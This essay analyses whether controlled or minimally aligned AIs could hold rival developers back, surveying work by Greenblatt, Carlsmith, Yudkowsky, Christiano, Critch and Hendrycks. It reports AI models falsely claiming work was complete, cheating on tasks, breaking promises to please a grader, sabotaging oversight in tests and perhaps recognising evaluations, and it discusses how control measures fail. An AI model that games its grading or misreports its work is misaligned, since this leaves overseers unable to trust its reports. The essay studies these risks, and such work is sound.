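Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that an untrusted AI may try something. They want to be sure that a scheming AI won't cause a catastrophe before somebody catches it, and they count catching it as a win. A company can dismiss scheming as a theoretical worry until it catches an AI doing it. The catch would show that something is seriously wrong and make the company far more likely to shut the AI down until researchers have a credible solution. Greenblatt told Filan that the developer should also inform the world, because other developers probably have similar AIs. The developer could then study what the AI had planned and how close it came to succeeding.

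Catching a guardian scheming helps its makers less than catching a research AI would. Suppose they need to hold rivals back for two years and catch their guardian scheming in the fourth month. They have avoided a catastrophe of their own making, but they have twenty months left and no other way to stop the rivals. They can switch the guardian off and hope that no rival finishes, or keep using an AI that they now know to be hostile. A guardian therefore has to meet a stricter standard than a research AI, because it must be harmless and also stay in service. A three-month pause delays a research project by three months, but a guardian that stops for that long may let a rival finish.

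Catching the guardian AI scheming could still stop rivals if the evidence persuaded governments to stop every developer. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a draft plan to accompany the 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they think it very plausible that a government would remain unconvinced by good evidence of scheming, or would be too incompetent to coordinate a slowdown. A company should therefore prepare for having to keep deploying its AIs even after repeatedly catching them misbehaving.

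### Where control gives out

Control does not work for arbitrarily capable AIs. People, and the weaker AIs they trust, have to judge what the stronger AI does, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect them to fail once the gap in ability is too wide. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also says that control becomes infeasible for sufficiently capable systems. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith similarly thinks that limiting an AI's options is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of AI motives by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

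Two AIs that do equally well on every task could be on opposite sides of the control limit, because the limit depends on more than general ability. A developer needs weaker AIs that it can trust, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were carefully colluding against its makers. The limit also depends on how much an AI thinks in a form that people cannot read. They believe control could work if some tasks took the equivalent of three months of unreadable human thought, but not if they took the equivalent of a thousand years. Unreadable thought is one of their main reasons for admitting that even the earliest useful AIs might be uncontrollable.

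Greenblatt and Larsen's plan defines a "maximum controllable AI" as the most capable AI that can still be controlled effectively. An AI exceeds this level if the countermeasures can no longer contain it, or if they are too burdensome for the amount of useful work they allow. A guardian's makers might accept a much heavier burden than a company selling a product would, as long as the guardian was still fast enough to keep up with the rivals.

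### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a target for developers between useful and uncontrollable AI. AIs in it could radically improve how the world handles AI risk, if people can get that work out of them, but countermeasures leave them no way to disempower humanity with more than a trivial probability of success. By handling AI risk, Carlsmith means making progress on AI safety and being able to judge how risky a development is and hold development back when necessary.

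He describes a plan in five steps, which he associates with Greenblatt and Shlegeris without being sure that they would endorse his framing:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Be able to get safety work of real value out of the AIs.
4. Do a great deal of that work.
5. Hope that things are much better afterwards.

The second step is a problem for anyone who wants a guardian, because a developer must stop making its AIs more capable to keep them both useful and controllable. This is viable only if its rivals also stop or are far enough behind, but the guardian was supposed to stop those rivals. The plan therefore depends at first on something other than the AIs, such as a lead over rivals, a law or an agreement.

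AIs can help improve the countermeasures that widen the zone, so Carlsmith sees a feedback loop in which using today's AIs safely makes it possible to use somewhat stronger ones safely. If the control limit is 80 and AIs at 70 help raise it to 90, the developer can then use AIs at 80 with the same margin and get better help with the next improvement. But AIs also speed up the development of more capable AIs, which creates a competing loop. The plan works only if the safety loop outpaces or restrains the competing one.

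The safety loop also relies on untrusted AIs to strengthen the measures that restrain them. One of Carlsmith's main worries is that power-seeking AIs would deliberately do worse work on safety than on anything else. A guardian's work is somewhat different, because a scheming AI might itself want the rivals stopped, since their AIs could become its competitors, and it might do that part of the job eagerly. But it might also secretly spare a rival's AI whose aims were close to its own.

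Carlsmith thinks the sweet spot is a good time for the world to use whatever restraint it can manage. Developers who pause earlier have less AI help during the pause, while those who pause later are working with AIs that could already overpower everyone. He does not think the argument is conclusive, because early pauses may give people practice and make later ones easier. He also grants that people are right to be skeptical of anyone who races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

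### From useful to able to stop every rival

If Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right, AIs become transformatively useful at a level of ability (U) below the limit at which they can still be controlled (C). A controlled guardian requires that the enforcement threshold (E), the ability needed to stop every rival, also be below C. Suppose U is 50 and C is 80. If E is 60, an AI with an ability between 60 and 80 could stop every rival and still be controlled. But if stopping every rival takes an ability of 90, no controllable AI could do it, even if everything in their essay is true.

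Karnofsky, Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not claim that a controlled AI could overpower every rival. In the enforcement on Karnofsky's list, an international agency uses AIs to monitor compliance and perhaps to obstruct dangerous systems, if it has enough authority. Somebody must already have made the agreement and set up the agency. Greenblatt and Shlegeris mention that AIs could help enforce government policy and devise better ways to track computing hardware, which would make restrictions easier to accept. They are hopeful that such help, or something else, will spare careful developers from having to race a rival toward a wildly superintelligent system, but they do not argue that the AIs' help would be enough.

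Greenblatt comes closer to proposing a guardian in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue with a critic of the approach. He lists several possible uses for controlled AIs, most of them ways of making later AIs safe. One is to work with governments, using the massive advantage these AIs provide, to ensure nobody builds more powerful AIs for a long time. He sometimes calls this "human-ish-level AI and bombs go a long way".

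The bombs presumably belong to the governments. The AI contributes wealth, research and perhaps better weapons, and a state supplies the force and the authority to use it. This greatly lowers the enforcement threshold, possibly into the range where Greenblatt expects control to work. But the state must be willing, and its advantage must be large enough to deter a rival state that also has bombs. Greenblatt offers the idea in a few lines, as one possibility among several, and doesn't work out how large the advantage must be.

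His critic doubts that the people who get such AIs first would use them to slow AI development, since they have incentives not to and the same AIs could help them defeat a slowdown. The critic also expects companies to use control mainly to get more AI development work out of their AIs, which would leave everyone less time. Greenblatt replied that this second possibility is not a reason for a company to avoid using control, but he conceded that it could make control research harmful on balance. He would rather restrict the growth of AI immediately, if that were feasible.

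In the most hopeful plan as of 2026, governments do the enforcing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The aim is to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan. Under such a plan, a controlled AI could assist inspectors without having to defeat anyone.

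Greenblatt and Larsen's plan is for a less fortunate world, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and has limited help. They call it a very rough draft and write that its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AIs. The company uses controlled AIs partly to buy time, for example by helping governments verify agreements or by developing weapons that could threaten data centers. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that AIs could hijack those weapons.

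They also say that AIs may become very useful for military work, hacking and surveillance only when they are substantially more capable than the first transformative AIs, which they define roughly as those that speed up the labor of AI research more than threefold. If so, much of a guardian's work would require capabilities well above U, and the existence of useful controlled AIs is weaker evidence that one of them could stop every rival.

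The default sequence in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* fits this reading. The company keeps its AIs under control while it learns to make them trustworthy, then hands management over to them. In some of the possible endings, the leading project stops its competitors through regulation or sabotage, but only after the handover, when safety depends on the AIs being aligned. The plan mentions an exception, in which the company keeps control of AIs near the maximum controllable level and uses them to gain a military advantage and much more time. That would be a controlled guardian, though the draft doesn't call it one and gives it only a few sentences.

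A variant gives up control of the AI without handing over strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that people might find it particularly easy to check whether an AI has built a working robot army, so they could leave that job to an AI too strong for them to contain. The plan would depend on methods of preventing scheming that work better than Greenblatt and Larsen expect, so people would be relying on having aligned the AI well enough for one limited task.

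## The case for aligning an AI that is just strong enough

The idea of aligning an AI for one limited job is older than the research on AI control. MIRI set it out in a December 2017 appeal to donors, reasoning backwards from a good future. People would need a stable period to work out what they wanted in the long run. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", when any of several developers might cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a new technology, which an AI would develop by carrying out a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering.

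MIRI called this AI a "minimal aligned AGI". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has roughly the breadth of human ability, and a "minimal" one has just enough ability to end the period of acute risk. Every further ability gives developers something else to align and another way to fail. On the invented scale, where the enforcement threshold is 60 and the alignment limit is 30, developers would have to raise the alignment limit to a little above 60 rather than to 95.

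Some readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then deploy. MIRI's staff corrected them, saying that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the AI for safety, and keep its ability as low as the job allows. The design should still work, or fail safely, if the AI turns out much smarter than intended. This partly answers the worry of Rogero's colleague that the right level of ability is too small a target. If developers aim for 62 and may miss by ten points, they need an alignment limit of at least 72 so that an overshoot of up to ten points does no harm.

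MIRI did not propose to build the AI itself. In its view, a project that did would need strong security, secrecy about its research, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also have to know what problem each part of the AI was working on. In 2017 MIRI thought no existing project met all these conditions. The leading developers are now only months apart, so the long lead has probably become harder to get.

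### The act that is easiest to align

The plan also calls for choosing, from all the acts that would stop the rivals, the one for which an AI is easiest to align. Yudkowsky measures the danger of an act by the thinking it requires from the AI. An act that involves alarming physical steps, but that the AI can work out by thinking only about chemistry, may be safer than one that produces only text but requires the AI to understand its readers' minds.

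*Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment theory, describes the kind of AI that suits this rule. Such an AI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort, whereas a "Sovereign" AI pursues long-term goals on its own. A task AI can ask its users what they mean, and its makers can limit its powers to what the job requires. They also have less to specify. Defining exactly what counts as curing cancer without harming patients is hard, but it may be easier than describing everything people value. The article claims only a modest gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

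Guarding the world against new AIs is never finished, so it does not look like a limited task. MIRI's plan gets around this by having the AI only design the technology, which people then use to hold rivals back. But the plan depends heavily on those people. Arbital warns that users of a task AI face temptation for as long as they have it, whereas the makers of a Sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it.

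In a discussion below the Arbital page, Christiano objected that an AI that waits for orders is at a huge disadvantage, because people have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. He preferred an AI that consults people occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what they would say. Yudkowsky thought it was probably much easier to get an AI to do a job with few side effects, and report the large ones, than to get it to predict people that well. He also feared that a powerful search would find fatal proposals that people would approve by mistake. Christiano expected most prediction errors to be harmless, since even a crude predictor would predict that people don't order their own deaths. They did not settle this, but Christiano's objection about speed is serious for a guardian that does more than engineering, because nobody can approve each step if it has to answer a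 rival AI's attack within seconds.

Limiting an AI's powers is also harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI* (2017), recommends an AI that never starts a dangerous search, rather than one that starts searching and is then blocked. But almost any goal gives an AI some reason to increase its own powers, and its makers would have to suppress that reason everywhere it arises. An AI can also often derive a particular skill from more general ones, so it may acquire a skill even if its makers leave it out of the training.

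Nobody has yet described an AI that is limited enough to be much safer and still able to prevent a catastrophe. Another Arbital page, *relevant limited AI*, presents this as an open problem and gives an example of a proposal that fails. In the example, an AI in a sealed box may output only formal proofs, and a separate program checks each proof, reports whether it is valid and deletes it. People could then learn quite safely which theorems are provable, but nobody has a plan for preventing a catastrophe with that knowledge, and other developers would go on building other kinds of AI.

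### What became of the plan

MIRI began a new research programme in 2017, partly to find out how developers could understand their AIs well enough to align them. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI's staff continued to recommend that frontier companies aim for the pivotal act that is easiest to align, while admitting that MIRI had no current plan for solving alignment. One reader replied that a pivotal act takes a great deal of good judgment, which people who advance AI capabilities have generally shown they lack.

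By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Until recently it had placed more hope in an aligned AI that would stop the spread of dangerous ones than in an international agreement. It changed its mind because it had become less hopeful of a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

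The failure of one small institute's research does not show that the alignment limit cannot be raised. The kind of AI that companies went on to build is a more worrying sign for the plan. MIRI had warned that developers would be unable to align most kinds of AGI after building them without delays of several years, and had asked them to choose designs whose internal workings they could understand. Companies instead chose large neural networks, and they cannot say what each part is doing.

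### Which job to hand over

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated which task would be the safest to give such an AI. Ngo suggested having it make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would take an extreme degree of alignment, so anyone who could do it safely should first stop the rivals in some other way that requires less alignment. He would rather have a superintelligence work on "engineering nanosystems", meaning machines on the scale of molecules, because he thought that an AI solving alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail.

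Molecular machines are a safer subject for an AI than AI code or psychology, if we judge a plan by the thinking it requires. An AI expert in AI code could build its own successor, and one expert in psychology could manipulate the people who supervise it. An AI that understands molecules very well and people very little would have neither advantage.

Ngo answered that alignment research consists of solving intellectual problems, which seemed to him less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world. In his view, the danger arises when a powerful mind thinks hard about a subject where dangerous strategies are easy to find. He guessed that the first workable method of alignment would be 98 percent avoiding such subjects and 2 percent thinking about one without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone.

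Ngo also thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

The two tasks also differ in how they deal with rivals. Molecular machines could stop them directly, but the enforcement threshold is very high. A solution to alignment helps only if it is easy enough for every rival to adopt, or if the developer uses it to align a second, stronger AI that can stop them. Ngo's task therefore suits a developer who has time for two steps.

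Developers have since moved toward Ngo's choice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AIs are automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but have not significantly sped it up overall. Language models also learn a lot of psychology from human writing, whether or not their work requires it, so they can hardly be kept as ignorant of people as Yudkowsky wanted.

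### How much alignment the job takes

In the essay that follows *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith makes the case for starting with safety research. The goal is what he calls an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is much easier. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also do it with an alignment MVP's help. Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could do expert alignment research. Developers may still lack a safe way to get that work from it.

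In his 2025 reply to Rogero, Greenblatt suggested that AIs just capable enough to take over the safety work might be much easier to align than wildly superhuman ones. Rogero answered that weak AIs pose the same fundamental problem as strong ones, because nobody knows how to engineer specific goals into an AI. His impression was that thoroughly aligning even a weak AI would take such a deep understanding of cognition that most of it would also apply to a superintelligence.

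Rogero and Greenblatt meant different things by alignment. Rogero meant an AI that steers entirely toward human values and would still do so after thinking them over. Greenblatt's standard was much weaker. He wanted an AI that robustly pursues the intended aims when people rely on it to do safety research and manage the situation. Such an AI doesn't scheme, accepts correction, and really tries to serve people's interests on open-ended work they cannot easily check. If it is powerful, its good behavior must also survive its own reflection, at least in a mundane sense.

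Greenblatt's standard is the right one for a guardian, because the alignment limit depends on what developers intend, and they may intend something narrow. Rogero's objection still applies, since developers who cannot specify an AI's goals have to infer them from its behavior. But under this standard, the objection does not settle in advance whether a guardian can be aligned. Training might produce dependable behavior at one level of ability and fail at the next, and only evidence can show where that happens.

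Suppose the alignment limit is 55 and the enforcement threshold is 60. If aligned AIs at 55 did research that raised the limit to 65, an AI between 60 and 65 could be both aligned and strong enough to stop rivals. Rogero doubts that aligned AIs could do this research, because he thinks no AI can make meaningful progress on alignment without being catastrophically dangerous. Greenblatt could accept that claim and still be right, because an AI at 55 is already above the danger threshold of 40 on this invented scale, and he hopes it would be aligned as well as dangerous.

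### Relying on the AI to choose well

Carlsmith's "spicy zone" is the range in which people are safe only because the AI chooses not to overpower them. If developers raised the alignment limit to 95 on the invented scale, this zone would run from 80 to 95. A guardian at 70 would be below it, and its makers could use alignment and control together. But if the rivals' defenses raised the enforcement threshold to 90, the whole window would lie inside the zone.

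Below the zone, an AI that seeks power causes a catastrophe only if the countermeasures also fail. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of seeking power and the countermeasures would then fail 10 percent of the time, the risk is 1 percent. Above the control limit, the countermeasures fail almost every time, so the risk rises to about 10 percent even though the AI is no less aligned than before.

People can enter the spicy zone while they are still supervising the AI. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good, and he thinks they could in principle keep playing that role with AIs significantly more capable than themselves. Such supervision can catch honest mistakes, but it would not stop an AI that had decided to get rid of its supervisors.

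### How well aligned the models of 2026 are

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Greenblatt reported that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems and made sloppy work look good. On some kinds of very hard task, he found that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. He was describing his own experience, not a controlled study, and he uses the models in an unusual way, often leaving them to work alone for a long time on very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check.

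Greenblatt tried to fix this with checklists and with other copies of the model as reviewers, but the first copy's write-up often misled the reviewers. He also had the software keep the model running until it stated that it had completed the whole checklist, and it sometimes stated this when it was plainly false. Yet when he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered that it hadn't. His measures solved about 80 percent of one aspect of the problem and 50 percent of another.

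He saw no sign of coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage. He suspected that training on tasks that are hard to grade had rewarded models for appearing to succeed. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually gone. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what is good.

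A guardian with these habits could fail even if it didn't want power. For example, it might have to inspect 400 data centers, read the logs of only 250 and report that it found nothing, while a rival trains a dangerous AI in one of the other 150. Going by Greenblatt's experience, the alignment limit for long work that is hard to check is below the ability of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so his experience doesn't show where the limit is now.

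A second piece of evidence concerns why a model behaves well. Models learn partly from an automated grader that scores their work, and a model may come to care about the grader's verdict instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right behavior, nobody can tell the difference by watching. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The measure is

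gap = R(grader wants completion) − R(grader wants honesty),

where R is the share of runs in which the model breaks its promise. A model that follows its developers would have a negative gap, because in each case the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader wants.

The models were snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise in 40 percent of runs when it believed the grader wanted completion and in 24 percent when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

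Højmark and his colleagues also ran a broader test with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They used four snapshots, 36 retrained copies of each and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later snapshots followed the grader's preferences more often over those of users, leadership or the law. The results changed much less over training when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, so the later snapshots had not simply become more suggestible.

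This evidence comes from a single training run of an older model, mostly on short tasks, and it doesn't show how o3 behaved after safety training. It still matters for the alignment limit because the training that made the model more capable also made its honesty depend more on what it thought the grader wanted. A guardian working against rivals would often have no grader, or one it could deceive. Højmark and colleagues say ordinary alignment training may not fix this, since a competent reward-seeker can score just as well as an aligned model. Developers who judge by good behavior in tests may therefore set the alignment limit too high.

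Google's tests more directly address whether a model would act against its makers. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two methods for finding out whether a coding agent would undermine the safeguards that oversee it. One places the model in simulated workplaces, and the other sets traps based on the code of Google's own alignment research. *Gram* (2026) used the first method to put Gemini models through 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, in many cases because they were overeager about their role or goal.

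The results for Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model that Google announced in October, were better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The paper also reports that another training run accidentally penalized a model for the shortcuts it wrote about in its reasoning, which taught it to mention them less. Argon's result is the most encouraging of the three for aligning a guardian, because sabotaging monitoring is the kind of disloyalty that would matter most. But Argon may have recognized the tests and passed them to get a good grade.

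If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate of sabotage is below about 3/n, so 300 clean trials leave room for a rate of 1 percent. A guardian in the spicy zone would need a far lower rate, because it would have opportunities to seize power for as long as it served. If it had one real opportunity each week for two years, and a 0.1 percent probability of taking each, it would have about a 10 percent probability of taking at least one. To rule out even a 0.1 percent rate with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 clean trials, and in each of them the AI would have to believe that the opportunity was real.

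## The case that many smaller steps can hold rivals back

The enforcement threshold looks so high in Yudkowsky's argument because an AI that has to stop every rival more or less by itself needs great ability. But the threshold also depends on how much people do. A reader of one of Critch's essays argued that someone who could build an aligned AI of godlike power in a basement would need no political ability, while a ruler who already governed the whole world would need no technical ability. Every realistic plan falls between these extremes, and needs more political ability if it has less technical ability, or the reverse.

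An AI that burns all GPUs for a single company is near the basement end. Christiano and Critch would start much nearer the political end. If inspectors, chip companies and governments did most of the work, the AIs helping them might stay well below the capability level at which control and alignment fail.

### Christiano's objections to a single act

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AIs are, and by using up the "free energy" on which an unaligned AI might otherwise grow explosively. Free energy means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as badly secured computers or easy profits. If careful developers' AIs have already secured the computers and made the profits, a rogue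 AI has fewer ways to grow. Together, such steps can greatly reduce the total risk even if no single one is decisive.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rivals' AIs have a 16 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that four separate measures each halve that chance. The yearly risk falls to 1 percent, and the ten-year risk falls from about 83 percent to about 10. Without any one of the four, the ten-year risk would be about 18 percent, so none of them is pivotal. A 10 percent risk is terrible by ordinary standards, but it is well within the standard that Yudkowsky sets for a guardian. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the measures work independently. If neither rivals nor ministers believe in the danger, rivals may ignore the alignment research and ministers may ignore the demonstrations, so several measures could fail together.

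Christiano also objects that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would give a company overwhelming force. The company would use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers, but could also use it to dictate a new world order. Christiano thinks existing states would correctly see this force as a threat to their existence and respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky assumes. He also thinks a covert takeover by an AI developer would be much harder. If he is right, a company's guardian has to overcome governments as well as rival companies, so the enforcement threshold for a company acting alone is even higher than Yudkowsky's yardstick.

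Christiano thinks the political route would be hard. He agrees with Yudkowsky that keeping people from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. A policy success on this scale would be historically unusual, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival by any route. Preferring a takeover would require extreme confidence about how governments behave, and Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about them to justify it. MIRI's later turn to policy work suggests that its leaders came to compare the two options in much the same way, though partly because they had lost hope in their own research.

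### Acts and processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes a large change in the world's course from the way people bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each carried out a part, with some designing the devices and others installing them on their own territory.

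He prefers a process partly because the intention to perform an act affects a company long before it has a guardian. The company has to recruit people who are willing to break into other people's property. These recruits will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and may come to distrust one another, and the chief executive will have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company. Competitors who hear of the plan will fear for their own equipment and hurry to get there first.

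Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies preparing them. A company close to a very powerful AI will already have built other AIs with surprising abilities, and it can show these systems to influential outsiders who had not believed such abilities were possible. The outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

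Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how the operators of the pulse network would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused monitoring. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought that vague plans sound less frightening, and that nobody could tell whether Critch had a better one until Critch described it in more detail.

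This criticism is fair, because the immune system does use force on anyone who won't cooperate. Dividing the work among many institutions still involves force, but it changes who uses it and who can refuse. Police who seize a server under a warrant answer to a court, unlike a company that melts its competitor's chips on its own authority.

Other commenters raised practical objections. One argued that a system able to recognise rogue AIs would need many inputs and complicated, constantly updated software, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. Another thought that a pulse weapon without a nuclear charge would still need an ordinary warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile, possibly into another country.

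The commenters also disagreed about whether a process is safer. One pointed out that when American regulators held up COVID tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did far more harm. A plan with many participants may similarly be too slow to prevent a disaster, even if it is unlikely to cause one. Another reader replied that people who look only for pivotal acts will never consider, for example, a measure with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of developers each year to take safety seriously. But even if that measure worked, about a third of developers would still be careless after five years, and one careless developer can be enough to cause a disaster. Such gradual measures need to be combined with something that restrains the last few.

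### Inspecting a treaty

States could restrain rivals by agreement, but a treaty would need verification. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a bare promise to halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and if nobody can check, each side will suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. States resist verification because inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

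An AI could help here by examining the code and commands at a data center and reporting only whether the site was creating forbidden models. A human inspector would remember everything else they saw. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of AI speculative but increasingly plausible.

The AI inspector would have to read code well and detect attempts by its hosts to fool it, but it would not have to invent anything. It is also easier to control than most guardians, because a system that can output only "complies" or "does not comply" has few ways to cause harm directly. It could still lie, and each state would suspect an inspector that the other had trained. Both would need to examine the AI and watch it being installed, so some of their distrust of each other would shift to the software.

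People would still have to sign the treaty, admit the inspectors and punish anyone who cheats. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that this would be far harder than banning chemical weapons, because people already found those weapons repulsive and nobody was making a fortune from the equipment that produced them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, added that the chemical weapons ban depended heavily on the weapons having little military value, and that armies have used them since. The ban on biological weapons went worse. After agreeing to it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the United States could not be sure that the programme existed.

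AI resembles biological weapons in that states have strong reasons to cheat, but a large training run is harder to hide than a laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centers easily. This advantage lasts only as long as dangerous AIs need large data centers.

### Controlling the supply of chips

Shulman had more success changing Yudkowsky's mind about chips. Yudkowsky had compared an AI ban to a ban on advanced metal forging, which he thought countries would accept only under threat of military action. Shulman answered that metal forging is cheap and done worldwide, while the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the chips' circuits, and each of its newest machines has more than 100,000 parts.

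Yudkowsky wrote that this had changed his view somewhat. He thought controlling the supply of AI chips might take only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War rather than the Second. He still worried that this control would not last, because other countries could copy the supply chain, even if their chips were a generation or two behind. Stopping them might mean firing cruise missiles at every new lithography plant, including those of former allies.

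To estimate how long a lock might last, Yudkowsky asked Shulman to imagine that aliens had landed and carried off some of ASML's staff. Shulman guessed that the world would fail to rebuild the industry in two years but succeed in ten. Yudkowsky found this reasonable, as far as his limited knowledge went. Shulman also mentioned an industry estimate that a self-sufficient supply chain would cost at least $1 trillion. China had spent tens of billions on its own supply chain and won some of the market for older chips. Shulman thought it would be substantially more likely to succeed if it spent a trillion.

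By Yudkowsky's yardstick, a guardian must hold rivals back for six months to three years. The estimate of two to ten years for chip control is long by comparison, and chip control needs hardly any help from an AI. But a lock on lithography stops only the production of new chips. Developers would keep the chips they have, and better algorithms would let them do more with those chips every year. So even if governments could limit the growth of computing power for two to ten years, rivals might still be able to train a dangerous AI within that time.

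Governments can also track existing chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to do so. Every sale or transfer would need a licence that names the recipient, and officers would visit data centers to compare the chips with the records. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could make the chip report its location, stop working unless somebody renewed its authorization, and connect only to approved chips. Signal delays can locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to detect that it has crossed a border but not to find the building it is in.

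They don't expect these measures to provide perfect security. They mainly aim to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small rogue states, which can't make their own. A great power with its own chip industry could decline to use the firmware, so the measures work against such a rival only as part of an agreement or while it depends on foreign chips.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Great powers might restrain one another without any agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors think they already do, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival approaching a dominant AI has to worry that the rival will either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dictate terms. The state will therefore disable the project before it is finished. If every state expects this, none will make an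 open bid for dominance.

A state can escalate against a rival's AI project in steps, beginning by spying on the developer. It can then sabotage the project secretly, for example by corrupting the training data or the model, and later attack the cooling or power systems openly over the network. The next steps are missile strikes on data centers and then threats against things unrelated to AI. The early steps take little effort. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in an office chat program or a phone is enough to spy on most AI companies, and that training runs are so unpredictable that the victim may not recognise sabotage. Building a data center deep underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

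States could do all this with people, although an AI skilled at hacking would help. The political demands are harder to meet. Each side has to know which actions the other would punish, believe the threat, and not mistake a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing on the steps of the ladder beforehand, placing large data centers far from cities, and accepting inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves customers.

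If *Superintelligence Strategy* is right, rival states would disable a project to build a guardian because it would be meant to stop all the others. The paper makes this point against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Satellites could easily observe such a project, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The paper predicts that it would lead to extreme escalation. A guardian that belonged to several great powers together would provoke less fear, but those powers would already have the agreement that the guardian was meant to replace.

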